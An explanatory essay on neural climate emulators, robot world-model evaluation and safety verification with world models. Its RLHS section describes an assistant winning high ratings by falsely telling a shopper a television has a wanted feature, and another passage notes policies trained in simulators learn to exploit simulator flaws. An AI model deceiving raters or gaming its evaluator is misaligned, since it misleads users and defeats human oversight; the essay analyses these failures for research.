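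Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "diverge". Every emulator of a chaotic system will diverge from the true trajectory, but whether it must also leave the range of realistic states is a separate question. On the second point, Köhler accepts that long rollouts can stay stable for systems that repeat or whose statistics stay constant, and cites Thermalizer among his examples. Systems that settle into a steady state are also easier, and networks designed to respect conservation laws can help with some others. Most of the long climate runs fall within these exceptions because their external conditions repeat or stay fixed. In his view, the hard cases are systems that neither repeat nor keep the same statistics.

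His reason is that a conventional solver can get its stability from mathematics, while a network gets its parameters from fitting data. Even if a network's design allows perfect stability, training is unlikely to find the exact parameters that achieve it. In his experiments, emulators rarely got their relative error much below 1%, while a good solver can reduce it to the computer's rounding error.

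But a network doesn't have to be precise to be stable, as the uncorrected CAMulator showed. Köhler found that an emulator can accumulate error more slowly than the solver that produced its training data. This can occur when the network's design happens to counteract some of the solver's errors.

Long runs alone can't prove that an emulator is stable. LUCIE's 100 runs totalled 10,000 simulated years without a reported blow-up. If blow-ups occurred at random and at a constant rate r per year, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−10,000r), which falls to 5% when r is about 0.0003. On that assumption, we could be fairly confident that LUCIE blows up less than about once in 3,000 years. But the runs are far from 100 independent tests, because they all start from the same state and use nearly the same network. Guan and colleagues kept the differences between the copies small to avoid blow-ups.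 The runs also couldn't reveal a fault that takes 300 years to develop, which only a mathematical proof could rule out.

Köhler suggests asking instead how long the emulator needs to be accurate. A 30-year plan for a dam takes about 43,800 six-hour steps, less than a third of LUCIE's century. But rainfall, land use and the climate may all change during those 30 years, which makes the dam operator's problem one of those Köhler considers hardest.

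## Climate emulators when the conditions change

LUCIE, Samudra and ACE2 can run for decades or centuries and keep reproducing a climate like the one in their training data. An emulator can get these statistics right and still wrongly forecast how the climate would respond to an action, because very different mechanisms can produce the same long-run averages.

### Two reservoir models with the same averages

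Let x be the water level in a reservoir, in metres above or below normal. Two models predict tomorrow's level from today's:

- Slow model: x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise
- Fast model: x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + noise

The noise stands for the weather and follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.44 metres in the slow model and 0.87 metres in the fast one. With these values, both models have a long-run average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre, so their histograms are identical. On 2.3% of days in both models, the water is more than 2 metres above normal, which is high enough to flood a nearby road.

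Now suppose a new release rule leaves an extra 10 centimetres of water in the reservoir every day. In the slow model, 90% of each day's excess is still there the next day, so the average level rises by

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 metre.

In the fast model it rises by 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 metres. The road now floods on 16% of days in the slow model and 3.6% in the fast one.

The dam operator can't choose between the two models by comparing century-long histograms, but can by looking at the order of the days, because the correlation between one day's level and the next is 0.9 in one model and 0.5 in the other. A model would learn this correlation from ordinary one-step training, and in a system this simple it is enough to predict the response to any steady push. It may not be enough in a real reservoir. If a spillway starts to carry water away at 3 metres above normal, and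 the level has never been that high, the records don't show the spillway's effect.

### A stable emulator with the wrong response

Massy, Shamekh and colleagues (2026), in *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems*, found a similar failure in trained networks. They used Lorenz-96, a standard test system for atmospheric methods. It has 40 variables arranged in a ring, like measurements around a circle of latitude, and each changes at the rate

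dx_k/dt = x_{k−1}(x_{k+1} − x_{k−2}) − x_k + 16.

If the system's energy is the sum of the squares of its variables, the first term moves energy around the ring without changing the total. The second term removes energy, and the constant 16 adds it.

The researchers trained several stochastic interpolants, the kind of generative emulator that Zhou and colleagues tested on PlaSim, and ran each for a million steps. An unconstrained network came close to the right long-run distribution but eventually blew up. Another version rescaled the state during every step so that its energy always equalled the average in the training data. This version couldn't blow up, and its histogram was accurate.

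Massy and colleagues then applied a steady push to a few neighbouring variables. At its peak, the push was about four times as strong as the constant 16. The rescaled emulator stayed stable but responded wrongly. The push adds energy to the true system, but the rescaling removed it. Thermalizer's repairs may carry a similar risk when the flow is supposed to change.

### A pull that grows with the state

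The researchers' own emulator limits the energy without fixing its level. Some parts of its network can only move energy around within the state. Another part must remove energy at a rate set by a constant γ, and another can add energy up to a limit.

Let r be the size of the state, so that its energy is r², and let F be the largest push the network can generate. The part that adds energy can raise r²/2 at a rate of at most F × r. The part that removes energy lowers it at a rate of at least γ × r². Once r exceeds F/γ, the drain is always stronger, whatever the network has learned. Random noise adds only a limited amount more. Over a full step,

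average of V(next state) ≤ e^(−γ) × V(present state) + c,

where V = 1 + r² and c is a constant. Massy and colleagues set γ to 1, which makes e^(−γ) about 0.37. This is a Foster–Lyapunov condition, a standard tool for proving that a random process settles down. Given a little noise at every stage, they proved that the emulator approaches a single long-run distribution from any starting state. The same holds under a constant push of any size. If the push varies over time but has a maximum strength, the average energy stays bounded.

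The inequality has the same form as the error recursion with L = 0.37, but it limits the size of the state, not its error. The limit is very loose: the network's internal push can reach 1,000 for each variable, so the proof allows typical values of around 1,000 in a system whose variables have a standard deviation of 6.3. It therefore rules out a blow-up but not a badly wrong climate. The proof also applies only to an idealised continuous process, which the computer approximates in small steps.

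Evidence of the emulator's accuracy therefore has to come from the experiments, and the results were good. On the 40-variable ring, the emulator responded to the push about as accurately as a convolutional network designed around two facts about the system, that each variable depends on its neighbours and that every part of the ring obeys the same rule. This design gave the convolutional network a large advantage and let it use only 1,665 parameters, compared with about 3.3 million for the emulator.

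A harder test had 36 slow variables, each coupled to ten fast ones that the emulators couldn't observe, much as a climate emulator can't observe every cloud. The energy supply also varied around the ring, which made the convolutional network unsuitable. A diffusion model reproduced the long-run statistics well but responded far too strongly to a steady push. Under a stronger push that rose and fell like a seasonal cycle, it started to become unstable when the push first reached full strength. The new emulator followed the average response throughout the 400 steps, although its estimate of the variance got worse.

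In a comparison of network sizes, the largest diffusion model, with about 500,000 parameters, had the lowest one-step error of the diffusion models but was unstable. A smaller one had the most accurate long-run distribution but responded unreliably to changed conditions. Choosing a model by either of the usual tests, one-step error or long-run distribution, would not have found one that responds correctly.

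The method takes a lot of computation for systems with many variables, so a global emulator would probably have to use it on a compressed state. The experiments also cover only one kind of change, in which a push is added to the state but the network's rules for what happens next stay the same. Extra water flowing into a reservoir is a change of this kind, whereas clearing the forest upstream changes the rules because it alters how rain becomes runoff. The Dreamer-style agent in *TAPE* also failed when the rules changed, and a guarantee of stability wouldn't make an emulator's predictions correct in that situation.

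### Training in winter, testing in summer

Testing an emulator in a future climate is difficult because nobody has measurements from one. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses seasonal change as a stand-in for climate change, training a model on one season and testing it on another.

To check whether performance across seasons predicts performance under climate change, one study trained 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall from temperature, moisture and air pressure. It trained each design on one season and tested it on the opposite one, then retrained it on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that performed better across seasons also performed better across four decades of climate change. The study found the comparison unreliable where climate change has had too little effect to separate good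 designs from bad ones.

The main test covers networks that run inside a conventional climate model and calculate the effects of clouds, convection and radiation that are too small for the model's grid. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared seven designs: five of the best entries in a public competition, an earlier leading network and a simple baseline. They trained each design three times for every combination of four seasons and four regions, producing 336 models.

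Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the researchers used a relative error. For a winter-trained model tested in summer, it is

(error of the winter-trained model in summer)/(error of a summer-trained model in summer).

If the errors are 3 and 2, the relative error is 1.5, so training in the wrong season made the error 50% larger.

For all seven designs, the relative error tended to rise with the difference between the two seasons. The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, so the overall difference explains roughly 12% to 29% of the variation in the logarithm of the relative error and is a weak guide to how much worse a particular model will do. One reason is that only some differences matter for a given prediction. Winter-trained models predicted radiation better in spring than in autumn. Spring differed more from winter overall, but it was closer in the temperatures that largely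 determine how much heat the air radiates downwards.

The evidence from Stanley-Clamp and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to work beyond its training data. They tested designs for only one part of a climate model. An emulator in normal use also trains on all four seasons, so an unusually warm March may resemble an April in its training data. On the other hand, they scored single predictions, and the larger errors could compound in a rollout.

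A smaller experiment on radiation compares physical formulas with neural networks. The formulas, which have only 38 adjustable parameters, lost the least accuracy between seasons but were the least accurate in the season they were trained on. Ordinary networks were much more accurate in their training season but lost more accuracy in other seasons. A network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies, each receiving only the physically relevant inputs, fell in between on both measures. One ordinary network was still more accurate than both the formulas and the network with separate parts in every season, even though its accuracy fell more.

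### Warmer oceans and a carbon dioxide calendar

The AI Model Intercomparison Project compares complete atmosphere emulators. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes eight models from six groups, all trained on the ERA5 weather record for 1979–2014. Each model simulated 1979–2024 with the observed sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs, then repeated the run once with the whole ocean surface 2°C warmer and once with it 4°C warmer.

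Two of the eight are versions of NeuralGCM, from Google Research. NeuralGCM uses a conventional physics solver for the large-scale motion of the air and a neural network for the processes the solver leaves out. The solver's equations for the wind should hold in a warmer world, but the learned part still depends on the climate of its training data. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues list the original 2024 NeuralGCM paper among the studies that evaluated models in other climates, most of which found some loss of performance.

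When given historical ocean conditions, the AI models matched a conventional climate model in reproducing the climate and its response to changing sea temperatures, though some underestimated the warming trend. With the warmer oceans, their predictions diverged. All eight had learned from the same record, which apparently didn't contain enough information to determine what happens in a much warmer world. Nobody has observed such a world, so researchers can judge the results only against physics-based models. Henn and colleagues add that a model that does poorly in these tests isn't necessarily less useful near today's climate.

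They also barred the models from using carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily, so a network can use it as a calendar and learn, for example, that a major El Niño belongs at a particular concentration. A related problem affects the warming trend. Suppose that over the training period the ocean warmed by 0.5°C, carbon dioxide rose by 60 parts per million, and the air warmed by 0.6°C. Two formulas fit equally well:

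- air warming = 1.2 × ocean warming
- air warming = 0.01 × rise in carbon dioxide

If the ocean then warms by 2°C while carbon dioxide stays the same, the first formula predicts 2.4°C of warming and the second predicts none. Physics-based models do warm in this situation. According to *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), versions of ACE2 that received carbon dioxide seemed to rely on its steady rise more than on sea temperature. Hiding some inputs during training and removing global averages together improved the emulator's results on unfamiliar climates. Leaving out carbon dioxide prevents this reliance, but then nobody can use the model to study the effect of changing carbon dioxide while sea temperatures stay the same.

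### Training on several levels of carbon dioxide

Another remedy is to train on climates with very different carbon dioxide levels. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) ran a physics-based model called SHiELD at one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide concentration of 363 parts per million. They let each climate settle, then trained ACE2 on 40 simulated years from each.

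They also connected ACE2 to a "slab ocean", which treats the upper ocean as a single well-mixed layer. Its temperature T follows

ρ × C × h × dT/dt = F + Q,

where ρ is the density of water, C its heat capacity, h the depth of the layer, F the heat arriving from the air and Q the heat that currents bring in. ACE2 predicts F, and the equation does the rest. An extra 4 watts per square metre would at first warm a 50-metre layer by about 0.6°C a year.

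The researchers then tested the emulator under conditions it hadn't seen:

| Carbon dioxide | What the emulator got right | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at three times the base level | Average climate, regional warming, most heavy rain | The very rarest downpours were too infrequent |
| Rising 2% a year for about 70 years | Trends at the surface and in the lower and middle atmosphere | Sudden jumps in the stratosphere |
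| Sudden jump to four times the base level | The final climate and the ocean's rate of warming | The air warmed far too quickly |

At three times the base level, the emulator's error in average surface temperature was 74% smaller than that of a coarse version of SHiELD, which uses about 25 times as much energy to run. For the change in temperature from the base level, the emulator's advantage shrank to about 25%, because the coarse model makes similar errors in both climates and they largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The coarse model therefore predicts the response nearly as well as the emulator despite having a much worse present-day climate. As with the two reservoirs, accuracy in the averages is weak evidence of accuracy in the response.

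The stratospheric jumps occurred when carbon dioxide was roughly 1.4 and 2.2 times the base level, between the levels used in training. Clark and colleagues suspect that the emulator had learned to associate each range of carbon dioxide with a typical state of the stratosphere, instead of learning how the stratosphere changes over six hours.

The sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide exposes the same weakness more clearly. In the training data, the air is always close to the usual state for its level of carbon dioxide. A network can score well by moving the air towards that state, without learning how much energy this takes. After the quadrupling, the emulated air quickly became about as warm and moist as in the settled high-carbon climate. The energy entering the atmosphere from above and below was far too little to explain this. The ocean warmed at a realistic rate, partly because several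 errors in the predicted heat flow cancelled out.

Clark and colleagues also changed only the carbon dioxide while holding the air and surface fixed. The infrared radiation that the surface emits should have stayed the same, because it depends on the surface's temperature. The emulator's prediction of it changed, because more carbon dioxide had always occurred with a warmer surface in training.

### Physics or wider data?

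No experiment here varies the range of training data and the physics core separately, so the comparison is indirect. Wider training data seem to have helped more than a physics core in predicting where the climate ends up. ACE2-SOM gave accurate results at an unseen level of carbon dioxide, while NeuralGCM's physics core doesn't by itself give the learned part information about how clouds behave in a warmer world.

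Training on a wider range of data helped less with the transition between two climates. Clark and colleagues trained further versions of ACE2-SOM on the simulation in which carbon dioxide rises gradually. These were slightly better at gradual change, but no better after a sudden jump. The coarse version of SHiELD handled the jump because its equations conserve energy, and Clark and colleagues speculate that the emulator will need more built-in physics too. Massy and colleagues' results also support building in physical structure, since their emulator predicted responses to large disturbances after training only on data from the undisturbed system. But they knew the true system and tested a design inspired by how energy flows through it. Physical structure can also be wrong or too rigid, as the emulator with fixed energy shows.

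Many practical questions don't need an emulator to go far beyond its training data. Three times the base level of carbon dioxide, for example, lies between two levels in ACE2-SOM's training data. The historical runs in the intercomparison continued for ten years past the training data, and the climate changed only modestly in that time. Emulators can also handle some unfamiliar conditions. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) reports that ocean emulators trained on a simulated pre-industrial climate could reproduce changes in the upper ocean under the conditions of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the year. The paper leaves out the ocean below 1,000 metres, where predicting long-term trends remains unsolved.

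### What records of other slow systems would need

Clark and colleagues could simulate new climates on demand. SHiELD simulates about 11 years a day, so the 120 years of training data amount to less than two weeks of computing. Someone who manages a river basin, a fishery or a forest can do the same only if a trustworthy simulator of it exists. Otherwise, varied training data has to come from historical records. An emulator trained on a simulator will also reproduce that simulator's mistakes.

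A large dataset can cover only a few operating rules. Forty years of daily measurements at a dam give about 14,600 rows, but if the managers changed the release rule only twice, the records describe just three rules. If both changes came during droughts, a model can't easily separate the effect of the rule from that of the weather. To separate them, the records would need to include similar weather under different rules, or the same rule in wet and dry years.

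They would also need to follow each change for long enough. The slow reservoir model completes 90% of its response to a new rule in about 22 days. If it kept 99.9% of its excess water each day instead of 90%, the same response would take more than six years. A ten-year record would then contain at most one complete response, with no second one for testing the model.

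## Judging an action by its simulated consequences

A supervisor choosing between two actions may not need to predict either outcome exactly. The dam operator can pick the better release rule if her simulator ranks the two rules correctly, even if it gets both outcomes wrong. Ranking the rules is easier than predicting their outcomes accurately, but how much easier depends on whether the simulator makes the same mistakes about both.

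### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose the town below the dam would run short of water on 40 days per decade under rule A and 60 under rule B. The simulator overestimates evaporation, which adds 30 days to each prediction, so it predicts 70 days for A and 90 for B. Both predictions are far too high, but the difference between them is still the correct 20 days in A's favor.

Now suppose rule B drains the reservoir below any recorded level, where the simulator wrongly predicts that plenty of water remains. It overestimates A's shortages by 10 days and underestimates B's by 25. It therefore predicts 50 days of shortage for A and 35 for B, so the operator wrongly chooses B. The ranking is wrong even though both errors are smaller than the 30-day errors in the first case.

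If D is the true difference between B and A, and e_A and e_B are the simulator's errors, then

simulated difference = D + (e_B − e_A).

A world model ranks two actions correctly whenever its errors in predicting their outcomes differ by less than the true gap between those outcomes, because error common to both predictions cancels in the comparison. Errors cancelled in this way when Clark and colleagues subtracted one climate simulated by their coarse model from another.

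If the two errors are random, each with standard deviation σ, and have correlation ρ, their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). If σ is 30 days and the errors follow a bell curve, the simulator puts the two rules in the wrong order about 7% of the time when the correlation is 0.9, and about 32% of the time when there is no correlation. The operator can raise the correlation by running both rules through the same simulated rainfall. This removes differences caused by chance variation in the weather, but it doesn't correct the simulator's errors about how the reservoir behaves when it is nearly empty.

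Comparing many options makes matters worse, because a search through simulated outcomes tends to select the options with the largest errors in their favor. If 100 rules are equally good and their errors are independent, the rule with the best simulated result will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is.

### Ranking robots in generated video

The best evidence on ranking comes from robotics, because researchers can run the same policy in a simulation and on a real robot. DeepMind's SIMA agent has acted inside worlds generated by Genie, but those worlds have no real counterpart to check the results against.

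Most of these studies report Pearson's correlation, r, between simulated and real success rates. It equals 1 when the results lie on a rising straight line. If every policy succeeded half as often in the simulator as in reality, r would still be 1, so a high value doesn't mean that the simulated success rates are accurate.

For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. Given a view of the scene and the robot's planned movements, the model generates the frames that four cameras should record next. The policy then uses these frames to choose the robot's next movements. The test is therefore closed-loop, and a mistake in the video can change what the robot does.

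The researchers compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. Each policy faced 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged every eight-second rollout a success or a failure. Including later tests, the study used more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. Contact between the gripper and small objects was hard to simulate, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. These errors probably turn successful grasps into failures more often than the reverse, which would explain the low predictions.

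The team also changed the scenes with an image editor and built matching scenes in the laboratory. They added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, put a coloured cloth in the background, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation across conditions was 0.86, but the predicted success rates were again too low. All five policies that the researchers compared on unfamiliar objects did badly, so there was little difference for the simulator to detect.

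The researchers also used the simulator to look for unsafe behavior, which required no ranking. A simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved unsafely too. Testers can use simulated accidents to decide where to look, but a simulation without accidents is much weaker evidence, since the model may have missed the danger.

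### Longer rollouts and more forgiving judges

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended the rollouts to 30 seconds, or about 450 frames. They tested eight policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-world trials, and started each simulation from the first images of a real trial. Over 4,186 rollouts, the correlation between the simulated results and the leaderboard was 0.989. The rank correlation, which considers only order, was 0.970. Swapping two neighbouring policies would lower a perfect rank correlation to about 0.976, so the two orders were nearly identical.

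Part of this success comes from the scoring. A policy may pick up the right object, which then vanishes because of an error in the world model. Yes-or-no scoring would count this as the policy's failure. Jeon and colleagues instead had a vision-language model score the robot's progress from 0 to 5. They told it to look for simulation errors in the wrist camera's view and to judge progress from the two fixed cameras. The policy could then keep credit for its progress before the error. With yes-or-no scoring, the rank correlation fell to 0.922.

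The training method also had to preserve the effect of each action. Self Forcing trains video models on their own output, which can teach them to pair actions with the wrong results. For example, if the generated gripper is two centimetres too far left, the recorded action no longer leads to the recorded next frame. Jeon and colleagues instead start from noisy real frames, have the model denoise them by one step, and use the slightly flawed results as its history. Sometimes they skip the denoising and use the noisy frames directly.

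They measured LPIPS, the perceptual distance from the true frame (lower is better), on a small dataset of a robot pushing objects, in rollouts longer than the training clips. Their method scored 0.077, while Self Forcing scored 0.108, no better than ordinary teacher forcing at 0.106.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show spacecraft, mines and disaster sites. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, which comes from ordinary rooms. The simulator therefore ranked the policies in much the same order everywhere, but nobody ran the robots in a real spacecraft to check whether that order holds there.

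### How much a correlation can prove

Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.95 for the company's own model, GWM-1, based on eight policies and 1,450 simulated rollouts. About ten people rated each rollout, so the individual scores are probably reliable. But the correlation has only eight points, one per policy, and rating more rollouts would make those points more precise without adding any. If the policies were a random sample, a standard calculation would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.99.

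*OSCAR* (2026) also reports a significant correlation, using seven policies in 65 sessions, but its test is easier because the model receives the movements that the real robot made and generates matching video. If the real robot reached for the wrong object, the simulated one will too. A supervisor checking an action in advance has no such recording, so the closed-loop tests are more relevant.

How closely simulated results match real ones also depends on the world model. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues) compared three robot policies and found that simulated success correlated highly with real success. A summary by Papernotes puts the correlation at 0.78. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) found that making the model's latent states easier to predict, with the training budget fixed, raised the correlation between simulated and real policy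 evaluations by as much as 0.45.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GigaWorld-1* that, for evaluation, following the robot's actions over a long rollout matters more than short-term realism. They studied seven world models and 324,000 short simulated segments, joined into longer episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each. People scored the episodes from 0 to 3, giving 2 to an ugly video with the right outcome and 1 to a convincing video with the wrong outcome. This scoring system favours their conclusion, but it also reflects a supervisor's need for the simulation to get the outcome right.

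### A bad policy that looked better than a good one

An earlier WorldGym experiment closely resembled the second reservoir example. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) took true success rates from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator. They first tested OpenVLA, a policy that had supplied some of the world model's training data, and then added random noise to its actions.

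| Policy | True success | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA, average of the four | 67% | 42% |
| With noise of 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the world model preserved both the order among the noisy policies and the order of difficulty among the four groups of tasks. But it ranked the normal policy below the least noisy of them. The normal policy was 58 percentage points better in reality and 8 points worse in the world model. The margins of error are wide, about 15 points for the noisy policy, so another run might restore the right order. Even then, most of the 58-point difference would be missing.

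The world model also underrated familiar movements and tended to invent successes for unfamiliar ones. These invented successes are dangerous for a supervisor because unfamiliar actions most need checking. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* similarly warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

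Training a policy inside a simulator directly rewards it for finding such flaws. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies in WorldGym, then tests them both there and on real robot arms. The simulated tests last up to 40 steps. A vision-language model judges every rollout five times, and the majority vote decides. Repeated votes reduce random judging errors, but if the video shows a success that couldn't happen, all five votes may be wrong.

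### Longer rollouts for robot learning

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, tested how the length of imagined rollouts affects what a robot learns from them. They trained a small second policy to correct the actions of an unchanged vision-language-action (VLA) model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

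The VLA model proposes 50 actions at once, which the researchers divide into ten groups of five. The second policy adjusts the first group, the world model predicts the resulting latent state, and the second policy uses that prediction to adjust the next group. A separate network checks each predicted state and gives a reward of 1 if the task looks finished.

Tang and colleagues compared rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 control steps, and the longer ones produced better policies. Each prediction covers five control steps, so these rollouts are only 2, 5 and 10 model steps long. The longer rollouts probably helped because a short rollout from the middle of a task ends before the robot can finish, so it earns no reward. Longer rollouts reach success from more starting points, provided the predictions are good enough. The method couldn't go beyond 50 steps because the VLA model proposed no actions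 past that point.

The researchers also ran three world models for 100 control steps, or 20 predictions, on ten unseen recordings from LIBERO's long tasks. The first, modeled on an earlier system called LeWorldModel, learned by teacher forcing. The other two trained on their own predictions. The second received a training signal only for the last prediction in each window, and the third, the researchers' full method, received a signal for every prediction.

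| World model | PSNR at step 100 | Success of the policy trained in it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 15.5 | 61.4% |
| Own predictions, last one scored | 23.8 | 68.0% |
| Own predictions, all scored | 25.2 | 71.2% |

The PSNR gap between the first and last models corresponds to about a threefold difference in typical pixel error. In several of the rollouts shown, the teacher-forced model's pictures began to go wrong around step 50. By step 100, they were severely corrupted in all three examples from the long tasks.

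The policies learned from rollouts of at most 50 steps, which ended before the poor model's predictions were at their worst. The policy trained on that model's rollouts still did better than the unmodified VLA model, which succeeded 52.0% of the time. But a policy that copied expert demonstrations, using the best model's latent states and no rollouts, reached 68.0%, so poor rollouts may be less useful than imitation alone.

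The signal used to judge a rollout mattered too. When Tang and colleagues rewarded estimated progress instead of finished tasks, the policy did worse. They think the progress estimates were unreliable in states that the expert demonstrations didn't contain. Even if a rollout is accurate, a policy can learn the wrong behavior from it when the reward is wrong.

### Showing raters the aftermath of advice

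A judge can see whether a robot's task worked because it is over in seconds, but people who rate advice usually have to guess how it will turn out. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. An assistant can therefore get high ratings by making raters expect a good result that never comes.

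Suppose a shopper wants a television with a particular feature, and the only one in stock lacks it. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0 to the shopper. A false answer leads to a useless purchase, worth −1. But a rater who believes the false answer expects a good purchase, worth +1, and so prefers that answer. As in the second reservoir example, the error depends on the action, because the false claim raises the expected value only of the answer that contains it.

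Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS: Mitigating Misalignment in RLHF with Hindsight Simulation*, try to correct this by simulating what happens after the advice. One round of their method goes as follows:

1. The assistant answers the user.
2. A language model simulates the user's decision and what the user learns afterwards, such as whether the television has the feature.
3. The rater sees this aftermath before scoring the answer.
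4. The training algorithm uses the score in the same way as ordinary feedback.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, using two common training algorithms. During training, language models stood in for the human raters. They then ran an online study with real users. Those who used assistants trained with hindsight achieved their goals more often and reported higher satisfaction than those who used assistants trained with ordinary RLHF.

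Their theoretical analysis suggests that hindsight can help even when the outcomes come from the assistant's own world model, because the rater no longer relies on an expectation shaped by the assistant's answer. But the simulation must still distinguish good advice from bad. If it also assumed that the television had the feature, the false answer would again get a high score.

The simulation covers only what follows the advice: the user's decision and their discovery of whether the choice met their need. That is enough to expose a false claim about a television. With so few simulated events, errors have little room to compound, unlike in a month-by-month prediction of a household's finances over ten years.

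Cutting a simulation short can change how actions rank. Suppose an action produces a benefit or cost every month, and each month counts for 99% as much as the one before. A 12-month simulation would leave out 0.99¹², or about 89%, of the total weight. Advice that saves money for a year and causes large losses afterwards could receive an excellent score, even if every simulated month were correct.

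### Proving that an action is acceptable

Ranking shows a supervisor which option looks better, but both options could be unacceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter check with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

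The case for an explicit model is that a proof can cover every situation the model allows, while testing covers only the situations someone tries. Engineers can also inspect the model's assumptions. For example, they can look up the largest flood in a reservoir model and dispute it, which is much harder when the assumption is spread across millions of network weights.

Such a proof doesn't need an exact forecast. Suppose a reservoir covers 10 square kilometres, its water stands 5 metres below the top of the dam, and its gates can release 400 cubic metres per second. If the model allows a storm to bring in at most 500 cubic metres per second for three days, then with the gates fully open the reservoir gains at most 100 cubic metres per second. That raises the water by about 0.86 metres a day, or 2.6 metres in total, so the water stays below the top of the dam in every storm the model allows.

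But the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If 700 cubic metres per second arrive instead, the water rises by about 2.6 metres a day and reaches the top in less than two days. The proof is still mathematically correct, but it applies only to the milder storm in the model.

The main objection is that nobody has an adequate model of society. A new release rule may change what farmers plant, where people build and whom they elect, which changes the conditions the model describes. Even for machines, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that physical systems keep changing and that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in the training data. A model that allows a broader set of possibilities is more likely to include the truth, but if it allows almost anything, the verifier can't prove that any useful action is safe.

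Many checks don't require a model of society. The reservoir calculation uses the area of the lake, the capacity of the gates and a limit on the inflow. Engineers can measure the first two but may disagree about the third. A similarly narrow model may be enough for a verifier to block dangerous commands to a medical pump or a section of a power grid.

This reply is persuasive for harms that the narrow model includes. But a proof that the water stays below the top of the dam doesn't show that a town will have enough to drink in eight years, or that farmers won't move onto the flood plain because the river now looks safe. Adding those effects to the specification would again require the missing model of society.
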